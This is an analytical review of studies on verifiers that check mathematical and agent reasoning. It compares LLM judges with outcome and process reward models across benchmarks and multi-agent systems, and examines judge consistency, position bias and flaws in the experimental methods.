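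Choosing from a larger set can be harder for a judge in other ways too. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick a sound record over four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one alternative. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a random guess is right half the time with two records and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

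### Better labels, worse choices

A verifier can be more accurate than another at labeling steps but worse at choosing solutions, as an invented example shows. The example has 100 questions with three candidate solutions each. All three candidates are right on 50 questions, one is right on 30, and none is right on 20. A random pick gets 60 questions right on average, and the oracle score is 80. Right solutions contain no errors, and each of the 120 wrong solutions contains exactly one.

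Verifiers P and Q never mark a valid step as wrong. P finds the error in all 60 solutions to the 20 hopeless questions, but on the 30 mixed questions it finds the errors in both wrong solutions 6 times and in neither 24 times. Q finds no errors on the hopeless questions, but on the mixed questions it finds the errors in both wrong solutions 24 times and in neither 6 times. The system picks at random among the candidates without a marked error.

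| | Verifier P | Verifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps found | 72 of 120 | 48 of 120 |
| ProcessBench-style F1 | 75 | 57 |
| Questions answered correctly | 64 | 76 |
| Share of available gain | 20% | 80% |

P gets 6 of the mixed questions right by finding the errors and another 8 by luck (a third of the other 24). Q gets 24 right by finding the errors and 2 by luck. P is clearly better at finding errors, but most of the errors it finds are in questions where no choice would have been correct.

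Another cause of real reversals is that AIME-style grading ignores the reasoning, so a verifier can lose a point for correctly marking down a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5 percent of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8 percent of those to Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the rates may be different now.

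Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why their model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors but the worst of three at choosing among eight answers. The model could have chosen better, since at least one of the eight answers was right for 74.7 percent of questions, about 10 points above the share it got right.

A reversal may also arise because the two tests use different material. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter verifiers with the same method, one on PRM800K and one on their own labelled proofs. The PRM800K verifier scored higher on ProcessBench, with 83.0 against 74.9. But when each verifier had to choose among 16 proofs of olympiad-level problems, the PRM800K verifier picked a correct proof 33.2 percent of the time and the other 35.9 percent, while random choice would have achieved 32.4 percent. The PRM800K verifier accepted about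 79 percent of all proofs, whereas human graders had passed 30 percent.

These gaps are small, and there were only 30 problems. The direct test on the same collection of proofs ranked the two verifiers in the same order as the selection test, with balanced accuracies of 57.0 for the PRM800K verifier and 66.4 for the other. ProcessBench, which has short solutions, was a poor guide to performance on olympiad proofs.

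A verifier's direct accuracy seems to predict how well it selects solutions when both are measured on the same solver's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested every pairing of 12 solvers and 12 verifiers. The solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution, up to ten times. An estimate from a single round of verdicts predicted how much each pair would gain, and it did so better for ten attempts than for three. For agents that use tools, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on steps rises with accuracy on final outcomes, although models with similar outcome accuracy could differ markedly on steps.

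### Direct tests on olympiad mathematics

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test than ProcessBench. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a verifier can't just check the final answer. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, then spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They graded strictly, marking a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or relied on a result without proper justification.

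The study covers 29 verifiers, including prompted LLM judges (which it calls generative critics) and process reward models. Each verifier labelled every step, and a solution counted as correct only if all its steps passed. In a separate task, the verifier had to locate the first error. The scores below are calculated the same way as the ProcessBench F1.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
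|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

MAS-ProVe uses FARE-20B, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20B, as its judge and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its process reward model. Even without the fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 13 to 29 points in all three tasks.

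At locating the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's balanced accuracy on this task was still 49.4 percent. Together, its two scores imply that it passed about 98 percent of flawless solutions and located the error in only about 1 percent of flawed ones. The weaker LLM judges generally failed in this way, by approving almost every step. Pandit and colleagues describe the process reward models' first-error scores as below random guessing, which they set at 50, but that baseline is too high. A solution has about nine steps, so a verifier that guessed where the error was would score far lower.

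One of the mistakes a judge missed was in Gemini's solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini claimed that two expressions were equal for every input but had shown it for only one input. The judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the gap.

Letting a judge reason for longer improved its accuracy. The F1 score of gpt-oss-120B on step labels rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20B barely helped. The effect of the prompt varied by judge. Deriving the first error from a judge's step labels, instead of asking for it directly, raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 45.3 to 57.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

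#### Proofs with machine-checked labels

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Claude model writes a proof and pairs each sentence with a line of Lean code, without seeing whether the code works. The first line that fails marks the first wrong step, and every later step counts as wrong too. Since code can fail when the mathematics is correct, another model call uses the error message to try to determine whether the mathematics or only the code is wrong.

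The LeanPRM-Bench test has 100 correct proofs and 100 incorrect ones, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Under the test's labelling rule, this means finding the first error or recognising that there is none. Claude Opus 5 labelled every step correctly in 80.3 percent of proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71.7 percent.

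Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In one set of runs, all four models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. If all 26 of those labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score only 87 percent. The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 audit steps that their method had marked as wrong. It judged 13 of 30 to be sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error.

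The 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on similar proofs scored 74.7, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. But on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, its balanced accuracy was 72.8, compared with 83.1 for Sonnet. It probably learned, in part, the labelling convention of its training data.

#### Do small models suffice?

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on judging human-graded olympiad proofs as correct or incorrect. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models' main weakness was leniency. They accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

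The small models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues had a model judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The small models trailed by up to about 25 percentage points.

Their judges made two characteristic errors. Sometimes a judge repeated the proof's faulty argument and approved it. At other times it filled in a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if nothing had been missing. One remedy was a prompt that told the judge to try repairing the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair. Strictness alone is not enough, because a prompt that demanded severe step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

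The researchers then combined eight prompts in a panel of twelve calls to one model. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls approve it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, close to the leading models. A multi-agent team that used the panel to check every agent's message would need twelve calls per message.

High accuracy is also less reassuring when correct proofs are rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* reports a trial in which GPT-5 judged 48 incorrect proofs of two very hard olympiad problems. It rejected 41, an accuracy of 85 percent, but every proof it approved was wrong. Taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this, nor did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison.

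### When there is no answer key

Measuring either kind of accuracy requires known answers. An open problem has none, so we can check little besides whether verifiers agree with one another. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a multi-agent system built to work on such a problem and reports what its verifiers did.

Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest fraction of the communication that the adversary can erase without stopping the message from getting through, which mathematicians know is between 3/5 and 2/3. The system's agents write proofs in ordinary language, which a program like Lean can't check directly. When the agents present an attempt as complete, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve it. Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different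 one of these models as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

None of the twelve attempts that reached the reviewers passed. In ten cases there was no usable review from Claude, because the program could not read any output (eight times) or the connection to the model failed (twice). The program recorded each failure as a rejection, so these attempts could not have passed however good they were. The operators could not tell this from the results, where the rejections looked like proper caution.

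Rejecting everything is especially bad in research, where a valid proof may turn up only once in many attempts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that verifiers for scientific discovery should first keep false rejections very low, and only then screen out as many invalid solutions as they can, since experts will review whatever remains.

The opposite error, accepting a wrong proof, may also have occurred. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, each claiming that the answer is exactly 2/3. With Gemini as its only verifier, the system would have accepted all three as solutions to an open problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models as reviewers was essential. This is plausible, but Gemini was also the prover in the run that produced ten of the twelve attempts, so the problem may have been that a model was grading its own work.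 No expert has judged the three proofs, and the main evidence against them is that GPT-5.4 rejected them.

The reviews caused a further problem. Another model extracts lemmas (small results that later proofs can use) from the attempts and the reviews, and stores them in a library that all the provers share. Of the 93 lemmas, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One of them states that balancing two quantities gives 4/9, "not 5/8". A reviewer wrote this to correct a mistake in a bad proof, but in the library it looks like an established fact. About 12 percent of the library's answers to provers cited at least one lemma of this kind, though Xu and colleagues did not test whether these lemmas misled any prover.

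## The three verifier types compared on AIME and GAIA

Venkataramani and colleagues compared one verifier of each type on AIME and GAIA, with GPT-5-mini as the LLM judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the process reward model. They expected the judge to do best, and it had the highest score in 24 of the 36 settings in their main experiment. The reward model had the highest score in the other 12, and the process reward model never did. On average, the judge led the reward model by about 2.7 percentage points.

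### Six teams, two checkpoints, three candidates

GPT-5-mini also wrote the agents' messages in all six multi-agent systems. Three of the systems (Debate, AFlow and ADAS) have a fixed design. AFlow searches for a workflow over 20 rounds, then applies it to every question. One AFlow workflow generates a short answer and a step-by-step answer, combines them, and uses a program to check the resulting number. In ADAS, a "meta-agent" writes the code for new agent designs and improves them over five rounds.

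The other three systems adapt to each question. MaAS selects a set of agents from a large space of possible designs. DyLAN starts with four agents and runs for up to four rounds, and MAS-Zero designs a new team for every question.

AFlow, ADAS and MaAS need questions for their search or training, so Venkataramani and colleagues set aside 20 percent of each benchmark for this and tested these systems on the rest, which was 24 of the 30 questions from each AIME year and about 82 of the 103 from GAIA. They tested Debate, DyLAN and MAS-Zero on every question. A fair comparison is therefore between verifiers within one system, because the systems were not all tested on the same questions.

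| System | Design | AIME questions per year | AIME 2024, unverified | AIME 2025, unverified | GAIA, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Fixed | 30 | 74.13 | 61.87 | 31.07 |
| AFlow | Fixed | 24 | 65.67 | 59.72 | 11.50 |
| ADAS | Fixed | 24 | 62.49 | 54.17 | 19.30 |
| MaAS | Adaptive | 24 | 76.39 | 58.33 | 20.97 |
| DyLAN | Adaptive | 30 | 81.11 | 65.55 | 19.37 |
| MAS-Zero | Adaptive | 30 | 37.78 | 35.56 | 10.47 |

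MAS-Zero's scores are low partly because the researchers restricted it. To save money, they let it design only one team per question. They also removed the standard methods it normally includes among its candidates, such as plain step-by-step reasoning, so that the score would reflect only the designed team.

Adding the verifiers required only small changes to each system's code. A wrapper around each agent's call, or around the whole round, generated the three candidates and returned the one the verifier chose. In the main experiment, the verifier also received everything the agents had written so far.

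Six systems, two kinds of checkpoint and three benchmarks make 36 settings, which give 108 scores with three verifiers. Each score is reported as an average of three runs.

A verifier that picked one of three candidates at random would match the unverified baseline on average, because a random pick is statistically the same as generating only one candidate. A verifier that scores well below the baseline is either unlucky or tends to select worse candidates.

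A verified team makes three times as many calls as the baseline, and the study doesn't test that many calls without a verifier. A majority vote over three complete runs would have been an obvious choice for AIME. Without such a test, we can compare the verifiers with one another but can't tell whether any of them improves on using the extra calls without a verifier.

### The scores

The table below gives the change from the unverified baseline in percentage points. Each cell lists results for the LLM judge, the outcome reward model and the process reward model, in that order, with the best in bold.

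| System and checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, agent | **+7.0** / −2.5 / −6.0 | **+1.1** / −7.4 / −4.8 | **−0.8** / −6.0 / −4.9 |
| Debate, iteration | −1.5 / **+7.0** / −3.8 | −8.5 / **−4.1** / −7.3 | **+1.6** / −10.5 / −7.9 |
| AFlow, agent | **+10.7** / +10.6 / +8.5 | **−1.4** / −1.4 / −2.8 | **+10.2** / +6.6 / +3.1 |
| AFlow, iteration | **+3.8** / −12.9 / −4.6 | **+0.7** / −5.6 / −9.7 | +7.1 / **+10.1** / +2.4 |
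| ADAS, agent | +10.8 / **+11.4** / +5.6 | +4.2 / **+6.9** / −5.3 | +1.6 / **+2.8** / +0.4 |
| ADAS, iteration | **+8.3** / +4.2 / +1.4 | **+6.9** / +5.6 / +0.1 | **+3.6** / +0.4 / −0.8 |
| MaAS, agent | +4.2 / **+7.6** / +6.9 | **+2.8** / −6.3 / +1.4 | **+5.9** / +4.4 / +3.7 |
| MaAS, iteration | +0.8 / **+9.7** / +5.6 | **+9.7** / +5.6 / +5.6 | **+10.2** / +6.3 / +3.3 |
| DyLAN, agent | **+4.5** / −4.4 / −3.3 | +4.5 / **+6.7** / +2.2 | −1.3 / **+0.0** / −2.9 |
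| DyLAN, iteration | **+3.3** / −2.2 / +1.1 | +5.6 / **+7.8** / +2.2 | **−3.9** / −4.5 / −9.7 |
| MAS-Zero, agent | **+10.0** / +1.1 / −4.4 | **+6.7** / −6.7 / −15.6 | +6.9 / **+8.7** / −0.3 |
| MAS-Zero, iteration | **+12.2** / +7.2 / 0.0 | **−7.8** / −10.0 / −10.0 | **+7.5** / +4.5 / −2.3 |

The judge had eight wins and the reward model four on every benchmark, for totals of 24 and 12. The judge also beat the unverified baseline most often.

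| Verifier | Best of the three | Above baseline | Average change, AIME 2024 | Average change, AIME 2025 | Average change, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 24 of 36 | 29 of 36 | +6.2 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Reward model | 12 of 36 | 22 of 36 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Process reward model | 0 of 36 | 16 of 36 | +0.6 | −3.7 | −1.3 |

These effects are modest. The judge's average gain is about two of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 and less than one on AIME 2025. Some scores barely exceed the baseline, such as the reward model's score with DyLAN on GAIA, which was 0.04 points higher.

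The process reward model did badly even in mathematics, which it was trained on, and its worst average change was on AIME 2025. It beat the judge in only three settings, two of them with MaAS on AIME 2024, and beat the outcome reward model in seven. Averaged over all 36 settings, results were 1.5 points worse with it than with no verifier, even though it required three times as many calls to the agents' model.

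### A win, a tie and a reversal

The judge's clearest win on AIME 2025 was with MAS-Zero, when the verifier chose after every agent's call. In 90 attempts (three runs on 30 questions), MAS-Zero answered 32 correctly without a verifier (35.56 percent), 38 with the judge (42.22 percent), 26 with the outcome reward model and 18 with the process reward model. Both reward models therefore did worse than expected from random choice.

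AFlow's scores on AIME 2025 at the same checkpoint are much closer, at 58.33 with the judge and 58.32 with the reward model. This counts as one of the judge's 24 wins. But AFlow's three runs on 24 questions make 72 attempts, so each right answer is worth 1.39 points. Both scores therefore correspond to 42 right answers, and the 0.01 difference must come from rounding.

Two other AIME gaps between the judge and the reward model are also smaller than the effect of one right answer on the score. On AIME 2024, again with verification after every agent's call, the judge led by 0.17 points with AFlow and the reward model led by 0.60 with ADAS. If all three settings count as ties, the judge still leads by 22 to 11, so the near-ties don't account for its lead.

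With Debate, the better verifier on AIME 2024 depended on whether it chose after each agent's call or after each full round. After each call, the judge scored 81.11 and the reward model 71.67. After each full round, the reward model scored 81.11 and the judge 72.67, slightly below the 74.13 that Debate scored without a verifier. The reward model also led after full rounds on AIME 2025, with 57.78 against 53.33, but both scores were below the 61.87 without a verifier. On GAIA, the judge led by 12 points after full rounds.

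The ranking can differ even between years of the same competition. With MaAS, the reward model beat the judge at both checkpoints on AIME 2024 but lost to it at both on AIME 2025. The two exams have the same format and similar subject matter, so the reversal looks more like chance than a real difference between the verifiers.

### The team matters too

Venkataramani and colleagues describe the results for Debate, AFlow and MAS-Zero as especially erratic and see more natural signs of improvement in the other systems. The number of times a verifier raised each system's score only partly supports this. Each system has 18 verified scores, one for each combination of three verifiers, two checkpoints and three benchmarks.

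| System | Verified scores above the baseline |
|---|---|
| MaAS | 17 of 18 |
| ADAS | 16 of 18 |
| AFlow | 11 of 18 |
| DyLAN | 10 of 18 |
| MAS-Zero | 9 of 18 |
| Debate | 4 of 18 |

Almost every verifier helped MaAS and ADAS, but almost none helped Debate. The process reward model raised MaAS's score in all six settings. By this count, DyLAN belongs with the erratic group, since its score rose slightly less often than AFlow's. However, each system's baseline is an average of only three runs, and a baseline that was low by chance would make every verifier look good on that system.

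The choice of system can also matter more than the choice of verifier. On GAIA, plain Debate without a verifier scored 31.07. Only two verified GAIA scores in the main experiment were higher, 32.68 with Debate and 31.21 with MaAS, and both used the judge to choose after full rounds. The judge won more of the comparisons, but the highest AIME scores in the main experiment came with the reward model, at 86.11 for MaAS on AIME 2024 and 73.33 for DyLAN on AIME 2025.

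### Three different judges

A second experiment still ran the judge after each agent's call, but replaced GPT-5-mini with either GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker general-purpose model, or FARE-20B, the model fine-tuned for evaluation. There are 18 comparisons, one for each system on each benchmark. The scores below are averages over the six systems.

| Judge | Best of the three | Above baseline | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
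|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.3 | 55.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 71.2 | 57.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| FARE-20B | 10 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 74.9 | 60.5 | 22.5 |

In the remaining comparison, DyLAN on AIME 2025, GPT-4o-mini and FARE-20B tied for first place at 73.33.

#### Does a weak judge nearly suffice?

Venkataramani and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini differ much less as judges than as solvers. They conclude that checking a team's work takes less reasoning ability than producing it, and that small, cheap models could supervise larger systems. (The abstract words this differently, as a small gap between models acting as judges and as single agents, which the experiments don't measure.)

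Venkataramani and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini alone solved 58.3 percent of AIME 2024, but they give no such score for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 8.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini on the same exam. The test setups differed, but a gap of about 50 points is far too large for that to matter. As judges, the two models were only 3.0 points apart on that year's questions.

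A judge that picks at random on AIME 2024 still gets the unverified baseline, which averages 66.3 percent, whereas a solver that guesses at random gets almost nothing because there are 1,000 possible answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the score is only 7.9 points higher than with a random judge, so any two judges of even modest quality will have similar scores.

The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was useful but improved scores substantially less than GPT-5-mini. It raised the average score by 4.9 points on AIME 2024, 1.2 on AIME 2025 and 2.7 on GAIA, which are 62, 41 and 73 percent of the gains from GPT-5-mini.

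GPT-4o-mini also lowered scores in some settings where GPT-5-mini raised them. With MAS-Zero on AIME 2025, the unverified score was 35.56. GPT-5-mini raised it to 42.22, while GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 30.00. With Debate on the same questions, GPT-5-mini raised the score by about one point and GPT-4o-mini lowered it by more than seven.

Still, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the reward model at the same checkpoint in 12 of the 18 comparisons and lower in five, with one tie (AFlow on AIME 2025 again). Its average lead was 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.6 on AIME 2025, and the two were level on GAIA. This supports prompted judges more strongly than the comparison with GPT-5-mini as a solver does, because GPT-4o-mini could solve hardly any AIME problems itself.

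With DyLAN on GAIA, GPT-4o-mini scored 19.37 with a standard deviation of 0.95, exactly the same figures as DyLAN without a verifier. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. This is one of the two comparisons that GPT-4o-mini won outright.

#### Does training a judge help?

FARE-20B generally did best, leading in more comparisons than the other two judges combined. It beat GPT-5-mini in 12 of 18 direct comparisons, but the margins were small. On average, FARE-20B led GPT-5-mini by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.6 points on AIME 2025, and trailed it by 0.1 points on GAIA.

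Venkataramani and colleagues cite four results as evidence for the trained judge, describing each as the highest across all the experiments for the multi-agent system used, but three of them are not. FARE-20B's 22.50 with ADAS on GAIA is lower than the 22.90 that GPT-5-mini reached when it chose after full rounds. Its two MAS-Zero scores, 51.11 on AIME 2024 and 21.15 on GAIA, are lower than the 58.34 and 23.20 that MAS-Zero reached with an LLM judge and more rounds. The fourth result, 66.66 with ADAS on AIME 2025, ties with GPT-5-mini's score when it saw only the current step.

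The larger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. FARE-20B was fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20B, which is already a capable reasoning model, but nobody ran gpt-oss-20B itself as a judge in these teams. FARE-20B was also prompted to pick the best candidate instead of ranking them all. Its small lead could come from the fine-tuning, the original model or the prompt. We also can't conclude much about trained judges in general from only one.

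#### Picking the best judge afterwards

Venkataramani and colleagues also plot a "best configuration" for each system on AIME, which is the highest score the system reached with any of the three judges or with different amounts of context for GPT-5-mini. They report that it typically beats both reward models by significant margins. For DyLAN on AIME 2025, the best configuration scored 80.00, compared with 70.00 for GPT-5-mini in the main experiment and 72.22 for the reward model at the same checkpoint.

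The comparison favours the judges because the researchers tried more variants of them than of the reward models. They tested up to six judge configurations for each system and picked the best one using the same questions they report scores on. If six configurations were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be almost 4 points above their true level. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had tried as many variants of the reward models, or picked the configuration on one set of questions and scored it on another.

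### When MAS-Zero had more time

MAS-Zero is built to revise its own teams, so limiting it to one design was a severe restriction. In a further experiment, Venkataramani and colleagues allowed it five rounds and let the verifier choose among three candidates after each round. Every score went up, and the ranking of the verifiers changed.

| Verifier | AIME 2024, one round | AIME 2024, five rounds | AIME 2025, one round | AIME 2025, five rounds | GAIA, one round | GAIA, five rounds |
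|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.78 | 44.45 | 35.56 | 40.86 | 10.47 | 11.93 |
| LLM judge | 50.00 | 58.34 | 27.78 | 44.42 | 17.95 | 23.20 |
| Reward model | 45.00 | 51.67 | 25.56 | 50.00 | 14.94 | 29.50 |
| Process reward model | 37.78 | 46.69 | 25.56 | 48.34 | 8.20 | 11.59 |

The LLM judge scored highest of the three verifiers on every benchmark with one round. With five rounds, the outcome reward model led by 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and 6.3 on GAIA, and even the process reward model beat the judge on AIME 2025. The outcome reward model's GAIA score was about two and a half times the score without a verifier, the largest improvement on GAIA from any verifier in the study.

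On AIME 2025, all three verifiers lowered MAS-Zero's score by 7.8 to 10.0 points when it ran for one round, but raised it when it ran for five. The researchers take this as a sign that verification could help more in longer runs. They varied the number of rounds only for MAS-Zero, so it's unclear whether longer runs favour reward models in general.

Some of these scores also seem to come from fewer runs than the rest of the study. If the judge's 58.34 percent on AIME 2024 came from three runs on 30 questions, it would mean 52.5 right answers out of 90. The reward model's 51.67 percent and the process reward model's 48.34 percent would also include half an answer. Two runs would fit all three scores. The reward model's top score of 50.00 percent on AIME 2025 is possible with three runs, but its reported standard deviation of 4.71 matches two runs with 14 and 16 right answers. If it did come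 from two runs, the reward model's lead on that test is weaker evidence than it looks.

The extra rounds are the study's best evidence against a general ranking of verifier types. Adding these three comparisons to the main 36 makes the tally 25 to 14, which hardly changes the overall result. But the main tally includes MAS-Zero only in its most restricted form, where the judge won five of six comparisons.

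### A surprisingly weak GPT-5-mini

In these experiments, GPT-5-mini working alone answered 42.0 percent of AIME 2025 questions correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 91.1 percent for the same model and competition, without tools. The most likely explanation is a difference in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI measured its score at high effort, but the default is medium, and developers can also choose low or minimal.

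The effort setting makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, found that the full-size GPT-5 at minimal effort was only about as capable as GPT-4.1, the previous generation. For GPT-5 mini on AIME 2025, LLMBase's *GPT-5 mini (minimal) vs. GPT-5 mini (high)* lists 46.7 percent at minimal effort and 90.7 percent at high effort, and its *GPT-5 mini (medium)* lists 85.0 percent at medium effort. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists 87 percent on a different test, a set of mock AIME problems, which is similar to the medium- and high-effort scores.

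The 42.0 percent in MAS-ProVe is therefore close to the minimal-effort score and less than half of what the default setting should give. Venkataramani and colleagues don't state which effort level they used. A tight limit on answer length could also have lowered the score by cutting the model off mid-reasoning, and so could a grading program that failed to read some of the answers.

No combination of team, verifier and context in the study scored above 80 percent on AIME 2025, while a single call to GPT-5 mini at its default setting scores about 85. If the teams ran at minimal effort, changing that one setting could have given better answers without a team or a verifier. More reasoning costs more per call, but running a verified team is expensive too. More reasoning also delays the answer. In LLMBase's measurements, the first word arrives after less than a second at minimal effort and after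 about 103 seconds at high effort.

The effort level also affects the comparison between verifiers, because GPT-5-mini was both the solver and the judge. Pandit and colleagues found that judges label steps more accurately when they reason for longer. If the judge in MAS-ProVe also ran at minimal effort, it might have won its 24 settings by a wider margin at default effort. If only the solver ran at minimal effort, the judge could have solved about twice as many AIME 2025 problems as the agents whose work it was ranking. It could then have picked good candidates largely by working out the answers itself, an advantage that neither reward model had.

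## Consistency and run-to-run noise

A verifier is consistent if it repeats its verdict on the same candidates, a multi-agent system if it repeats its answer to the same question, and an experiment if a rerun ranks the verifiers in the same order. One kind of consistency doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a reward model with a scalar head always gives the same text the same score, but the agents write different messages in every run, so the team's answers and the ranking of verifiers can change.

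### Asking a judge twice

An LLM judge normally generates its words partly at random, so its verdict can change from one call to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which two judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses on 29 tasks. On average, each judge changed its verdict about 14 percent of the time, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Each judge exceeded 20 percent on eight tasks, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini was about as inconsistent as a coin toss on one reasoning task, where its rate reached 56 percent.

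Even a 14 percent rate of changed verdicts adds up over a trajectory. A judge that checks every message of a three-round debate between two agents gives six verdicts. If each verdict independently has an 86 percent chance of staying the same on a second reading, all six match only 40 percent of the time. Over 22 steps, the chance is 4 percent. Many changed verdicts do no harm because the two candidates are equally good, but each one still changes the team's subsequent reasoning.

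A judge's consistency seems to depend on what it is judging. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges rate the same material three times and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27, DeepSeek-R1 0.51 and Qwen 3 0.56, all well below the paper's target of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. The judges were more consistent on two tests of summaries. They may also be more consistent on mathematics, because the correctness of a proof is better defined than the quality of a conversation, but the small models that Naik and colleagues tested on olympiad proofs also changed their verdicts fairly often.

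Averaging several readings helps a lot. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.75, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in scores came from real differences between the solutions. The average of five scores had a reliability of 0.94. This is what a standard formula predicts for k readings with a single-score reliability of r:

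reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging three readings would give 0.90, but a team with 22 steps would then need 66 verifier calls per question instead of 22. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that the judge makes in every reading.

Judge noise matters most when the scores being compared are close. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This is narrow enough to tell good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

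### Changing the order or the wording

Judges often change their verdicts when the candidates appear in a different order, though order should not matter. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test with 1,120 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3 percent of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2 percent with Llama 3 8B. Random verdicts would be inconsistent for about half the pairs, so Llama must often have chosen by position. Some of the inconsistency is ordinary run-to-run noise, because each order required a separate call to the judge. The paper's remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

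Strong models have the same problem in a subtler form. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other. To test whether these correct picks were lucky guesses, *Tampered ML* used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the reasons the models gave for them. The more capable models had identified the planted flaw in over 86 percent of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 92 percent, although it was among the models with the most visible position bias. A judge can evidently find a real error and explain it correctly, yet reach the opposite verdict when the two texts are swapped.

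Order effects remain even when a judge grades candidates one at a time, because the order of the rubric (the scoring guide in the prompt) also matters. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), switching from a fixed rubric order to a balanced mix of orders changed the top candidate on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. For gpt-oss-120B, the least biased judge on average, the range was still 21 to 38 percent. These were open-ended writing tasks, where the best two candidates may be almost equal, so the rate could be lower in mathematics.

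Position bias should have done limited damage in MAS-ProVe. The three candidates come from identical calls to the same agent, so a candidate's position in the list is unrelated to its quality. A judge that always chose the first candidate would do as well as random choice, which is equivalent to the unverified baseline. A judge that chooses by position in a quarter of cases loses about a quarter of its gain over that baseline but doesn't push the team below it.

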